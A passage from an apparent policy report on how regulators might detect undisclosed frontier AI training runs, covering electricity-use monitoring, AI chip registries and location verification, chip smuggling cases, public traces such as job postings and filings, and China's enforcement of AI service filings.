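A closer parallel comes from Chelan County in Washington State, where cheap hydroelectric power attracted cryptocurrency miners. Most of them paid their bills but ran heavy loads without the utility's approval. By March 2018, the utility had identified 28 unauthorised operations and shut down 19. It watched for sustained jumps in electricity use, among other methods, but it is unclear how many of the 28 it found that way.

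Malaysia's national utility, TNB, detected 5,133 electricity thefts of all kinds through smart meters between 2021 and 2025. The annual number rose from 379 to 1,900. Over roughly the same period, TNB found 14,489 premises where people were stealing power to mine cryptocurrency.

Sacramento's municipal utility, SMUD, gave the police lists of homes with high electricity use to help them look for cannabis. According to court filings, the threshold for high use fell from 7,000 kilowatt-hours a month in 2014 to 2,800 in 2023. A 16-chip site would use about 19,000 kilowatt-hours a month.

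These cases show that utilities can find loads of 20–40 kilowatts, but not how often they would detect AI chips. Nobody knows how many growers and miners went undetected. In nearly every case the customer was also stealing electricity or paying the wrong tariff, which gave the utility a financial reason to investigate. Utilities have no such reason to question a business that pays the correct commercial rate for steady demand.

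People also found many of the thefts without data analysis. Of the leads that five British suppliers received in 2013, 26% came from meter readers, only 8% from data analysis, and 24% from tip-offs, the police and other sources.

### The Sacramento lawsuit

SMUD's lists led to a court case over how far a utility may go to help the authorities search for suspects. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, and a private law firm sued SMUD and the city in September 2022, according to EFF's *Asian American Liberation Network v. SMUD, et al*. They represented an Asian American community group and, eventually, two individuals.

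The police had asked for data on every home in a postal area that used more than a certain amount of electricity, without a court order or any suspicion about a particular home. EFF argued in its *First Amended Petition for Writ of Mandate and Complaint* (2022) that this broke California's constitution and two state laws on customer data. EFF also said the searches disproportionately harmed the Asian community.

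False alarms were a large part of the problem. Privacy Guides' *California Court Ends Smart Meter Dragnet Surveillance Program* (2025) reports that SMUD sent police more than 33,000 tips. SMUD's own analysts admitted that high use could come from air conditioning, a heat pump or a large house.

EFF reports that the Sacramento County Superior Court ruled that the programme violated a state privacy statute, which bars utilities from disclosing residents' electricity data except in narrow circumstances. SMUD had relied on an exception for investigations, but the court found that the programme was not an investigation. It had treated all 650,000 SMUD customers as suspects instead of investigating particular crimes and identifying particular suspects, according to Techdirt's *Victory! Court Ends Dragnet Electricity Surveillance Program In Sacramento*.

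A trial court's decision doesn't bind other courts, and this one concerned homes. Parshall notes that the Fourth Amendment protects businesses less than homes against searches. Even so, if a California agency asked utilities to list every customer with steady, heavy demand, the request would clearly resemble the Sacramento case, and the agency would probably need a new law first.

### Who is allowed to look

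An AI regulator needs no special powers to buy satellite images, read published permits or consult Epoch AI's catalogue. These are also the only sources it can use freely to investigate a site abroad. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that drones and aircraft need access to the host country's airspace, and that monitoring electricity use requires the cooperation of local utilities.

Customer meter readings and feeder data belong to the utilities. The AI laws don't appear to let regulators search those records for unknown developers or inspect businesses at random. American agencies can use administrative warrants to enter commercial premises, as Parshall mentions, but only within an inspection programme that the law already authorises.

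Intelligence agencies have more tools. Scher and Thiergart list infrared satellites and sensors that detect underground construction among the methods these agencies could use. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, classify methods that need little or no access to the suspected country as national technical means. Agencies are unlikely to use such tools to check whether a start-up has filed its form in New York, and they may not share what they find with a state office.

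Satellite images and open sources are most useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites, according to Baker and colleagues in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). This approach is also easier legally. A regulator that already suspects a particular building, because of its cooling equipment or a permit, could ask for that one customer's electricity records, which would be much closer to the ordinary investigations that the Sacramento court had in mind.

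## Tracking AI chips from factory to owner

A data centre under 10 megawatts is hard to recognise from outside, but the chips inside it came from one of a few factories. If someone recorded each chip when it left the factory and each time it changed owner, a regulator could look up who has enough chips for a reportable training run. No AI regulator has such a record. Companies each hold part of the information, and smugglers have probably exploited the gaps between their records to move hundreds of thousands of chips.

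### From the factory to the data centre

The Taiwanese company TSMC made over 90% of the world's advanced chips in 2023, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. TSMC prints the circuits on silicon wafers with machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. In the next step, packaging, a plant joins each processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce. TSMC also dominates the packaging method that the leading AI chips use. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that because so few firms are involved, inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to the data centre.

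Concentration in the chip supply chain also lets inspectors check one company's count against another's. An H100 carries five stacks of memory. If a packaging plant received five million stacks and reported 900,000 finished H100s, it would have half a million stacks to explain. Some would be faulty or still in the warehouse, but a large gap would be hard to hide from inspectors who had both the memory supplier's count and the plant's.

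| Stage | Record | Who holds it | Where the trail can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Wafers made for each customer | TSMC | The customer may be a front company |
| Packaging | Memory received, finished chips shipped | TSMC and other packaging firms | The plant may write off good chips as faulty |
| Sale by the designer | Serial numbers and buyers | Nvidia and its rivals | A designer that keeps its chips has no buyer to record |
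| Server assembly | Which chips are in which server, and who ordered it | Supermicro, Dell, Asus and others | The buyer may not be the real user |
| Distribution | Invoices, customs declarations | Distributors, freight companies, customs | A reseller abroad may not tell anyone about the next sale |
| Data centre | Inventory and software readings | The owner | Outsiders normally can't see it |

Tracking has failed even at the first step, the sale from the factory. CSIS reports that the Chinese company Huawei allegedly obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. An exact production count would not have prevented this, because the orders did not name Huawei as the buyer.

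Chips become much harder to track after they leave the server maker. Export controls rely on somebody being able to check who has the chips after the sale, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the controls provide no way to do this. A customs declaration shows that a crate crossed a border on a certain day, but not whether it crossed another a week later.

Sales records would also miss many of Google's chips, so a complete record has to start at the factory. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?* estimates that Google holds about a quarter of the AI computing power sold since 2022, and that about three quarters of that share comes from chips it designed itself.

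### What a chip registry would contain

A chip registry is a record of who holds each AI chip and where. Each entry needs at least the chip's serial number, model, owner and location. An owner who sold a chip would report who bought it, and the buyer would confirm receipt. The seller would remain responsible for the chip until both had done so. Owners would also have to report chips that they moved or scrapped, and provide some proof that scrapped chips had been destroyed, so that they couldn't remove a working chip from the registry by reporting it as scrap.

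In September 2026, the Georgetown University think tank CSET recommended making a single body responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, even after several resales (*Tracking AI Chips*). Without such a body, each seller can truthfully say it knew its own customer, even if no one tracked the chip through later resales. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, the chip designers or a trusted third party could take on the role.

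An AI regulator would mostly want a list of the largest holders. The world had about 20.2 million H100-equivalents, according to the data Koopmanschap and Barten used. So at most about 700 owners could each hold the 29,000 needed for a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP, and at most about 7,000 could each hold the 2,900 needed for a 100-day run of 10^25 FLOP. Both lists are far shorter than the list of 180,000 American buildings with central chillers.

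The regulator would have to set the cut-off well below 29,000 chips to cover longer runs that use fewer. It would also have to find out who owns the companies on the list, since a dishonest developer could spread its purchases across several shell companies.

### How many chips an inspector has to check

A registry is only as good as the checks on it. An inspector would draw serial numbers from the registry at random, visit the addresses and ask to see those particular chips. Suppose 1% of the chips on the list have gone. Each draw has a 99% chance of landing on a chip that is still there, and the chance of this happening *n* times in a row is 0.99^n. It falls below 5% at the 299th chip. In general, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip:

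chips to check = ln 0.05 ÷ ln (1 − f)

Here f is the share of chips missing and ln is the natural logarithm. The number of chips to check depends on the share missing and hardly at all on the size of the list, so checking very few chips is enough to find a large shortfall.

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, may be a real case of missing chips. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to reporting cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). If the other 50,000 were missing, checking seven of the imported GPUs at random would probably have revealed it.

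| Chips missing | Share | Chips to check |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 of 136,000 (the gap at Megaspeed) | 37% | 7 |
| 29,000 of one company's 200,000 | 14.5% | 20 |
| 1,000 of 100,000 | 1% | 299 |
| 29,000 of 20.2 million worldwide | 0.14% | about 2,100 |
| 2,900 of 20.2 million worldwide | 0.014% | about 20,900 |

The worldwide figures look manageable, but they were calculated for a registry without mistakes. If clerks had entered the wrong address for 0.5% of chips, a sample of 2,100 would turn up about ten innocent discrepancies and, on average, three real ones, and inspectors would have to follow up all of them. The checks must also be unannounced, and they can't find chips that were never registered.

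### Locating a chip by the speed of light

Visiting thousands of chips is slow, so several groups have proposed checking their location over the internet. GPS is a poor choice because its signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre and are too easy to fake, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. The usual proposal measures how long a chip takes to answer a message:

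1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known address sends the chip a new random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and the time the reply took.

If a chip's reply to a signal arrives within 1 millisecond, the chip can be no more than 150 km away, because light travels 300 km in that time and the signal has to go there and back. *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* uses the speed of light in optical fibre, about 200 km per millisecond, which lowers the limit to about 100 km. The chip is usually much closer, because cables take detours and computers need time to respond. An operator can delay a reply to make the chip look further away, but can't make a signal travel faster than light.

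How well reply times can show that a chip is outside China depends on geography. The southern Malaysian state of Johor, which has many data centres, is almost 2,000 km from the nearest part of China. A chip that replies to a server there within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 km of it, even if the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum, so the chip cannot be in China. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply in about a millisecond, and ordinary network delays could make a chip fail even if it was where it should be. The method also needs trusted servers near where the chips are supposed to be.

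IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024) describes in detail a system for checking where chips are, and estimates that it would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. In a newer assessment, CSET still considers signal delay, backed by physical inspections, the best option, but calls the cost "non-trivial" and says that the method's serious shortcomings have received too little attention. CSET expects the checks to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive.

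Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its secret key. A correct signature would then no longer prove which chip produced it. They propose recognising each GPU by small physical differences in its hardware instead. Their prototype re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, though only in small tests.

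A regulator also learns little from a correct reply about who is using the chip. A circle with a 100 km radius around a landmark in northern Virginia would contain hundreds of data centres. An AI regulator may be more interested in chips that stop replying than in those that still reply, though a silent chip may simply be broken, switched off or kept offline for security.

### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

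Nvidia already has software that can do part of this tracking. Fleet Intelligence, announced in December 2025, lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use it. The software verifies the identity and location of Nvidia products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). The requirement doesn't cover American customers or foreign companies that buy chips for their own use.

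The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would legally require checks on exported chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed it in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia staff told him privately that the tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) adds that the staff never put this in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's questions.

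A House committee's March 2026 version of the Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that are sent abroad or change hands there. Permitted mechanisms include checking a chip's location by signal delay and periodic audits at the buyer's premises. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that owners could move chips before an audit they knew was coming.

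Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that congressional leaders then agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The text of the defence bill came out on 8 December and includes new chip-tracking requirements for businesses. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote that same week, so the requirements were very close to becoming law.

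The bill would do little for regulators in California, New York or Illinois, because it was written to stop exports to China. In the committee's version, a chip that stays in the United States needs no verification mechanism, so a covert project in Texas could buy American chips, keep them in the country and have nothing to verify. The European Commission might benefit more, since most AI chips in Europe are imported from American companies, but it would have to ask the Commerce Department for the results.

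### How many chips smugglers have moved

Smuggling to China is the best available test of how well current records work. It is a hard test because the buyers have a lot of money and the sellers risk prison. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

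Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's AI computing power, or enough for 22 training runs of 10^26 FLOP at once. The newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 for the same period, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. CNAS estimated 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000.

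These three estimates are not as independent as they look. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method. Epoch AI calculated its total in two ways and then blended the results:

- The first starts with chips that prosecutors or journalists say somebody diverted, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and scales the number up for cases nobody has discovered.
- The second multiplies the number of sellers on the Chinese grey market by the number of chips each one sells.

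The first method gives about 530,000 and the second about 700,000. These estimates are reassuringly close, but both have very wide ranges, and the first depends heavily on a guess about how much diversion is detected. Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI assumes that about 25% of diversion has been detected, with a plausible range of 10% to 80%, based on the rates for tax evasion (about 25%) and corporate fraud (about 33%).

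### What gave the smugglers away

The table lists the largest alleged diversions and several smaller American cases. Epoch AI collected the quantities, while the dates come mainly from prosecutors. Most of these cases are allegations not yet tested in court.

| Case | H100-equivalents | Period | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees (US indictment, March 2026) | 141,000 | 2024–2025 | Unclear; the Commerce Department had stopped shipments to the buyer long before the indictment |
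| Megaspeed (Singapore, under investigation) | up to 111,000 | 2023–2025 | Journalists compared imports with Nvidia's count |
| Aperia and Li Ming (Singapore, charged February 2025) | 15,600 | 2023–2024 | An anonymous tip, according to Singapore's government |
| Hao Global (Texas, guilty plea 2025) | 1,776 | October 2024 to May 2025 | Unclear |
| ALX Solutions (California, arrests August 2025) | 1,600 | October 2022 to July 2025 | Unclear; prosecutors cited export records |
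| Janford Realtor (Florida, charged November 2025) | 126 | Exports from October 2024 to January 2025 | Unclear; officers stopped later shipments |

In the Supermicro case, prosecutors say that a company in South-East Asia bought $2.5 billion worth of servers, more than it had the capacity to store or use, and passed most of them on to China. A registry could flag this kind of mismatch early by comparing each buyer's purchases with the power and floor space at its registered address.

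Checks by suppliers have a mixed record. One Chinese broker told journalists that Nvidia insisted on inspecting the installation of a $120 million order because of its size. Epoch AI still counts the order's 2,400 chips among its diversion cases. An inspection on the day of installation shows only where the chips are that day. Confirming that they stay there requires repeat inspections or chips that keep responding to a landmark server.

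Public trade records alone reveal very little. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation in Washington, searched Asian trade data for 2023 to 2025 and found 50 diverted shipments of Nvidia chips to Hong Kong and China, worth about $13.4 million. That is around half a per cent of the value in the Supermicro indictment alone. It also identified 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought in six months and named in their procurement documents. C4ADS says both counts almost certainly understate the traffic.

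American investigators have also hidden tracking devices in some AI chip shipments, but only in those already under investigation, according to OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*. The trackers therefore help to prove a suspicion rather than find new suspects. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security has very few staff and little money for this work.

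Several of these schemes ran for well over a year, much longer than a 100-day training run. If a covert project got its chips through similar channels and investigators were equally slow, it could finish training its model before anyone noticed the chips were missing, though the regulator might still learn afterwards who had them.

### The chips without a known owner

Epoch AI has come closest to building a public registry of AI chips, although it relies on company accounts, analysts' estimates and news reports rather than serial numbers. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to named companies, and attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners. These figures appear to count H100-equivalents rather than physical chips, since Epoch AI elsewhere describes 660,000 H100-equivalents as roughly 3% of the world's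 stock.

A training run of 10^26 FLOP, the American threshold, would need 29,000 chips, less than 1% of the remaining 3.36 million. The remainder would be enough for about 115 such runs at once, or more than 1,100 runs of 10^25 FLOP. Public ownership estimates therefore can't rule out a covert project, because it would use too few chips to show up in them.

Most of those chips probably have ordinary owners. The remainder belongs to a mix of well-known smaller companies and unidentified buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that somewhere between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner. Even the low end, 200,000 chips, would be enough for six training runs of 10^26 FLOP.

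The ownership data may also list many smuggled chips under the foreign companies that first bought them. The alleged diversions total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself, which implies a legal and domestic supply of about 1.2 million. The ownership data's figure for China is 1.12 million, close enough to that supply that it probably leaves out most smuggled chips.

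### Old chips, and what owners do with new ones

A registry started tomorrow would easily record new chips, but more than 20 million H100-equivalents are already in use. Governments could require owners to declare them, and honest companies would comply. A covert project's chips would stay off the registry unless old sales records or a search of its building revealed them.

Time will only partly solve this problem. If the world's computing power doubles in a year, chips made that year provide half of it, so a registry of new chips would soon cover most of the total. But the legal thresholds are fixed, so 29,000 old H100s are enough for a reportable run as long as they still work, however small their share of the world's computing power. Location checks on older chips depend on what software can add to the existing hardware. Transformer reports that such checks have been demonstrated on H100s,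 but earlier models may lack a secure enough key.

A registry's larger limit is that it shows who has chips but not what they are doing with them. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats a chip's location, user and use as separate things to verify by different means. The proposed location checks deliberately leave out use, and the campaign group CAIS Action Fund promotes them partly by pointing out that they would not let anyone see which models the chips were training.

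A registered developer could therefore carry out an undisclosed run on chips that were all present, correctly listed and responding to every message. Even the table's 20-chip check on a company with 200,000 H100s would miss the run, because no chips would have moved.

Renting also separates a chip's owner from its user. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers don't own the chips they use, so the registry would often list a cloud provider instead of the developer. In September 2026, Epoch AI began publishing separate estimates of how much computing five of the largest developers use (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026), but these would not cover an unknown developer. To find out who was using rented chips, the regulator would have to ask the provider for its customer records.

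Chips could in principle count their own operations and report the total, which would be much closer to what the AI laws regulate. Ansari found no working prototype of a tamper-resistant counter. He cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop one, and that it would then take another four years before enough of the new chips were in use.

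## Job postings, company filings and product launches as evidence

A company that wants customers, investors and staff usually has to advertise what it is doing. Its job postings, financial filings and product announcements are public, so a regulator can search them without new legal powers. They can help identify companies that train AI on rented chips, whose users often can't be identified from a chip registry. Chinese authorities have used such evidence to find companies offering AI services without the required paperwork, though covert projects leave far less of it.

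### What each trace can show

| Public trace | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Vacancies for pre-training or cluster engineers | The company plans to train its own models | It may never fill the post |
| Staff profiles | Experienced researchers have gathered at one company | Profiles may be blank or out of date |
| Research papers | Who works on what, and sometimes the chips and data they used | Leading developers now publish few details |
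| Securities filings and funding rounds | Whether the company could afford a large run | Investors' money may go on other things |
| Procurement notices | A public body is buying chips or AI services | Secret purchases don't appear |
| Model releases | Who offers a model, and where | The company may have built on somebody else's model |
| Leaderboard entries | Roughly how capable a model is | Capability is a poor guide to computation |

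American companies that raise money privately usually file a short notice, Form D, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. It names the directors and executives and gives the amount raised. The form also asks about revenue, but a company can decline to answer. The top revenue band is "over $100,000,000", so even a completed form can't show whether a company passes the $500 million revenue test in the state laws. Some companies raise money under a different legal exemption and file nothing.

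Full accounts are more useful, especially for ruling companies out. Suppose a company's accounts show that it spent $30 million on computing in a year. At $2 an hour, that would buy 15 million H100 hours, enough for about 2 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. The company could have passed the European threshold that year, but it could have passed the American one only if it also had its own chips or free cloud credits from an investor.

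A model can rank high on leaderboards without having crossed a regulatory compute threshold. DeepSeek-V3 was among the best open-weight models when the Chinese company DeepSeek released it in December 2024, but its published parameter and token counts imply only about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training, a third of the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. An analyst who assumed that every leading model exceeded the threshold would have wrongly flagged it.

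### From traces to a list of companies

An analyst could turn these traces into a list of probable frontier developers in five steps:

1. Collect the names of companies that have released a general-purpose model, appear on a leaderboard or advertise for people to train one.
2. Remove those that only offer other companies' models.
3. Estimate how much computation each remaining company could have used, from its chips, its spending or the finished model.
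4. Check the revenue of the company and its affiliates, and where it offers its models.
5. Search the register for each company under all its legal and trading names, and ask the missing ones to explain.

The last step requires a register to search. New York's public list will start in 2027, and the AI Act requires the European Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. California has no register, so an analyst there would have to check whether the company has published a safety framework.

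Elon Musk's company xAI is a good example of how much regulators can learn from the public record. In December 2024, it announced that it had raised $6 billion, more than 40 times the $140 million cost of a 10^26 FLOP run. In the same announcement, it described a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, and said it was training a model called Grok 3. It released Grok 3 in February 2025, and an early version ranked first on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers.

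At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days, and 50,000 would take about two months. The cluster had been running since at least September 2024, which was more than enough time for either. Some of the chips were probably running experiments or serving users, but xAI would still clearly belong on the list of companies likely to have passed the American threshold.

Applying the revenue test requires one more document. In March 2025, xAI merged with the social network X, formerly Twitter. Twitter's annual report for 2021, its last full year as a listed company, gives revenue of about $5 billion. X lost many advertisers after Musk bought it, but its revenue would have had to fall by 90% to drop below $500 million.

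An analyst has to check when a developer's legal duties take effect before treating a missing register entry as a violation. A search for xAI on a register in spring 2025 would have found nothing, because the duties had not yet begun. California's law took effect in January 2026, and the EU's grace period for older models runs until August 2027.

### Empty vacancies and private recruitment

*Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation* (2024), by economists Tania Babina, Anastassia Fedyk, Alex He and James Hodson, uses hundreds of millions of résumés and about 180 million job postings to identify companies that invest in AI. The method measures how many AI workers a company employs or is trying to hire. A bank with a big data-science team could score highly without training a large model, so finding frontier developers this way would require much narrower search terms.

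Procurement records have helped researchers study even a secretive buyer, the Chinese military. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy of CSET identified 343 AI contracts among more than 66,000 of the military's procurement records. The contracts showed in detail what the military was buying openly, but the researchers couldn't assess its secret purchases.

Neither study measured what share of companies training models above a compute threshold can be detected from public traces. Doing so would require a reliable list of those companies, including the ones that had tried to stay hidden.

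Job postings produce false alarms because companies don't always intend to fill the positions they advertise. The recruitment-software company Greenhouse classified roughly a fifth of the vacancies on its platform in 2024 as "ghost jobs" of this kind. A start-up might also advertise for pre-training engineers to impress investors, or leave a posting online long after abandoning the project it was hiring for.

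Regulators who rely on job postings can miss a developer that recruits privately. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, reportedly raised $3 billion within a year without releasing a product. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that the company discouraged its staff from naming it on their LinkedIn profiles. Job advertisements and profiles would have revealed little about it, but its funding made it famous. The $3 billion was enough to pay for a reportable training run many times over, but it didn't show that the company had carried one out.

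### China's search for unfiled services

China has much more practical experience of looking for AI companies that haven't filed. A company that offers its own model to the public files the service with the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). A company whose app only calls a model already on file registers the app with the CAC's local office. According to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), 1,245 services had completed a filing and 955 apps or functions had registered by 31 October 2026.

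Apps already in use must display the name of their model and its filing or registration number, either prominently or on the product's details page. An official can do a basic inspection simply by opening an app, looking for the number and checking it against the list.

In April 2026, China's internet regulator began a campaign against misuse of AI. Its first targets included missing filings. By early July, the authorities had taken action against more than 14,000 websites, apps, AI agents and other products, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). That total also includes products with weak content filters or no labels on AI-generated material, and the regulator didn't disclose how many lacked a filing.

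In *企业AI备案了吗？*, the Chinese lawyers 朱 and 吕 (2026) report that 868 services had filed and 530 apps had registered by the end of April, a total of 1,398. Even if only one in ten of the 14,000 products had no filing or registration, about 1,400 would have been missing from the register, roughly as many as were on it.

Officials found the products in several ways. The national regulator opened a page for public complaints. Beijing's office combined the platforms' own checks with routine patrols, technical screening and follow-up of tips. Guangdong's office used technical patrols and then had people review the results. Huawei added a check for AI filings to its app-store reviews. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that the app stores of Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo tightened their vetting and rechecked apps they already carried. No published figures show which method found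 the most violations.

App-store checks would be the easiest of these methods to copy elsewhere, because a few companies control how most apps reach phones. These checks would miss models that developers offer only through a website or directly to businesses.

Many of the companies in these cases are much smaller than a frontier developer. 朱 and 吕 describe a local inspection of a company that had added another firm's model to its product and assumed that the other firm's filing was enough. The regulator disagreed and made the company correct the problem. Two cases on the regulator's September list, in Xinhua's *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026), involved a related duty, the security assessment. Officials in Sichuan ordered a company to take down its chat and image-generation app inside WeChat because of this, and the app also lacked the required labels. Officials in Jiangsu warned a company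 whose two websites passed users' questions to several other companies' models.

Earlier figures also mix different violations. China dealt with more than 3,500 AI products between April and June 2025, mostly in a campaign against deepfakes and unlabelled content, according to Xinhua's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025). In Shanghai, the authorities removed about 2,700 AI agents, and unregistered services were one of six targets (TechNode, 2025). In November 2025, Shanghai's regulator had app stores take down 54 apps and penalised three websites that refused to change their practices, according to MLex's *Shanghai tightens AI enforcement, echoing Chinese government's broader crackdown* (2025).

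The 2026 campaign may have persuaded other companies to come forward. Between the end of April and the end of October, the number of filed services rose by 43% and the number of registered apps by 80%. The Chinese AI market was also growing quickly, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from fear of punishment.

None of these figures measures how well China could detect an undisclosed training run, because the rules cover only services offered to the public. Officials were looking for products that people could already find and use. They also did not have to establish how much computation had gone into a model, which an American or European regulator would have to do.

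### The Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI

Public documents can also show that a company has not published something it promised to. In September 2026, the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53 at least three times that year. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so the Midas Project could compare OpenAI's framework with the documents the company released with its models.

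OpenAI's framework, published in May, commits it to assessing every new model for four kinds of risk and assigning each a tier from one to three. The risks are cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over the model. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the published documents for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contain no tiers.

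OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It had tested GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under a different document, its Preparedness Framework, which it described as the foundation of its approach to serious risks. It said the May framework explains how its safety practices fit particular legal requirements.

This reply is weakest on loss of control. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess that risk, so results under it couldn't replace the missing tier. But the public documents can't show whether OpenAI assigned tiers internally without publishing them, and the complaint is an allegation rather than a legal finding. The penalty for a violation can reach $1 million, but only California's attorney general can sue for it.

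In an earlier dispute, over the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI argued that its safety framework was ambiguous about when extra safeguards applied. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode disagreed, as Fortune (2026) reported. In both disputes, OpenAI had announced the models itself, so outsiders could compare its release documents with the framework. If OpenAI had trained another model and used it only internally, there would have been no such documents to compare.

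### Projects with nothing to sell

A covert project can operate without customers and raise money privately, but it still needs researchers. Scher (2026) estimates in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers are able to advance frontier AI. That is few enough for an intelligence agency to watch for groups of them changing employer or disappearing from the scientific literature.

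In the best-known precedent, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed in 1942 that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He correctly inferred that their work had become secret and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a bomb programme. A similar halt in publishing would be much weaker evidence in AI today, because companies also keep their methods secret for commercial reasons. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, for example, left out the model's size, hardware and training computation.

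Employees sometimes reveal secret work in their online profiles. In 2015, the campaign group Transparency Toolkit collected some 27,000 LinkedIn profiles of people connected with intelligence work, and some of them contained the codenames of surveillance programmes. But the group could search for agencies and contractors it already knew about. Regulators looking for an unknown AI project would have no such names to search for, and its staff could keep listing their previous employer.

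Innocent career changes would also produce many false alarms. Suppose an agency watches 20,000 researchers, and a tenth of them change jobs or stop publishing in a year. It would have 2,000 people to investigate. If 50 of those people had joined a covert project, only one in 40 would be a real lead. Several researchers leaving the same team together would be more suspicious, but people also leave together to found ordinary start-ups.

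Scher argues that public sources might work well against people who break the rules openly, for instance by publishing forbidden research for ideological reasons. The International Atomic Energy Agency already analyses scientific literature to check on nuclear programmes. For covert projects, Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective methods. The paper is about research restrictions under an international agreement and gives no detection rates for these methods.

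Hiring may become a weaker clue as AI systems take over more of the research, because a developer could run a large project with fewer people. Scher points out that AI systems are easy to copy and considerably harder to detect than human researchers.

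## Working back from a finished model to how it was trained

Once a company releases a model, a regulator can examine it even if the company never declared the training run. The regulator can try to work out how much computation went into the model and whether it was built from somebody else's. A start-up with an impressive chatbot may have spent $140 million training its own model, or a few thousand dollars adapting an open model from Alibaba or Meta.

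Outsiders can identify which model another was built from much more precisely than they can estimate how much computation its training used. An investigator who has the weights of both models can use statistical tests to link them with almost no doubt, whereas estimates of training computation are often wrong by a factor of three or more.

### Estimating the computation

If a developer publishes the size of its model and the amount of training data, the standard formula gives an answer at once. For a dense model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

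6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is 3.6 times the European threshold and a little over a third of the one in California, New York and Illinois.

Anyone can count the parameters of a model whose weights are public, but the weights don't record how many tokens it was trained on. An analyst can still calculate how many tokens it would take to reach each threshold. A 400-billion-parameter model passes the European threshold after about 4.2 trillion tokens and the American one after about 42 trillion. Alibaba reported 36 trillion tokens for its Qwen3 models, so the developer of a recent 400-billion-parameter model could hardly claim to be below the European threshold, but it would remain unclear whether the model had passed the American one.

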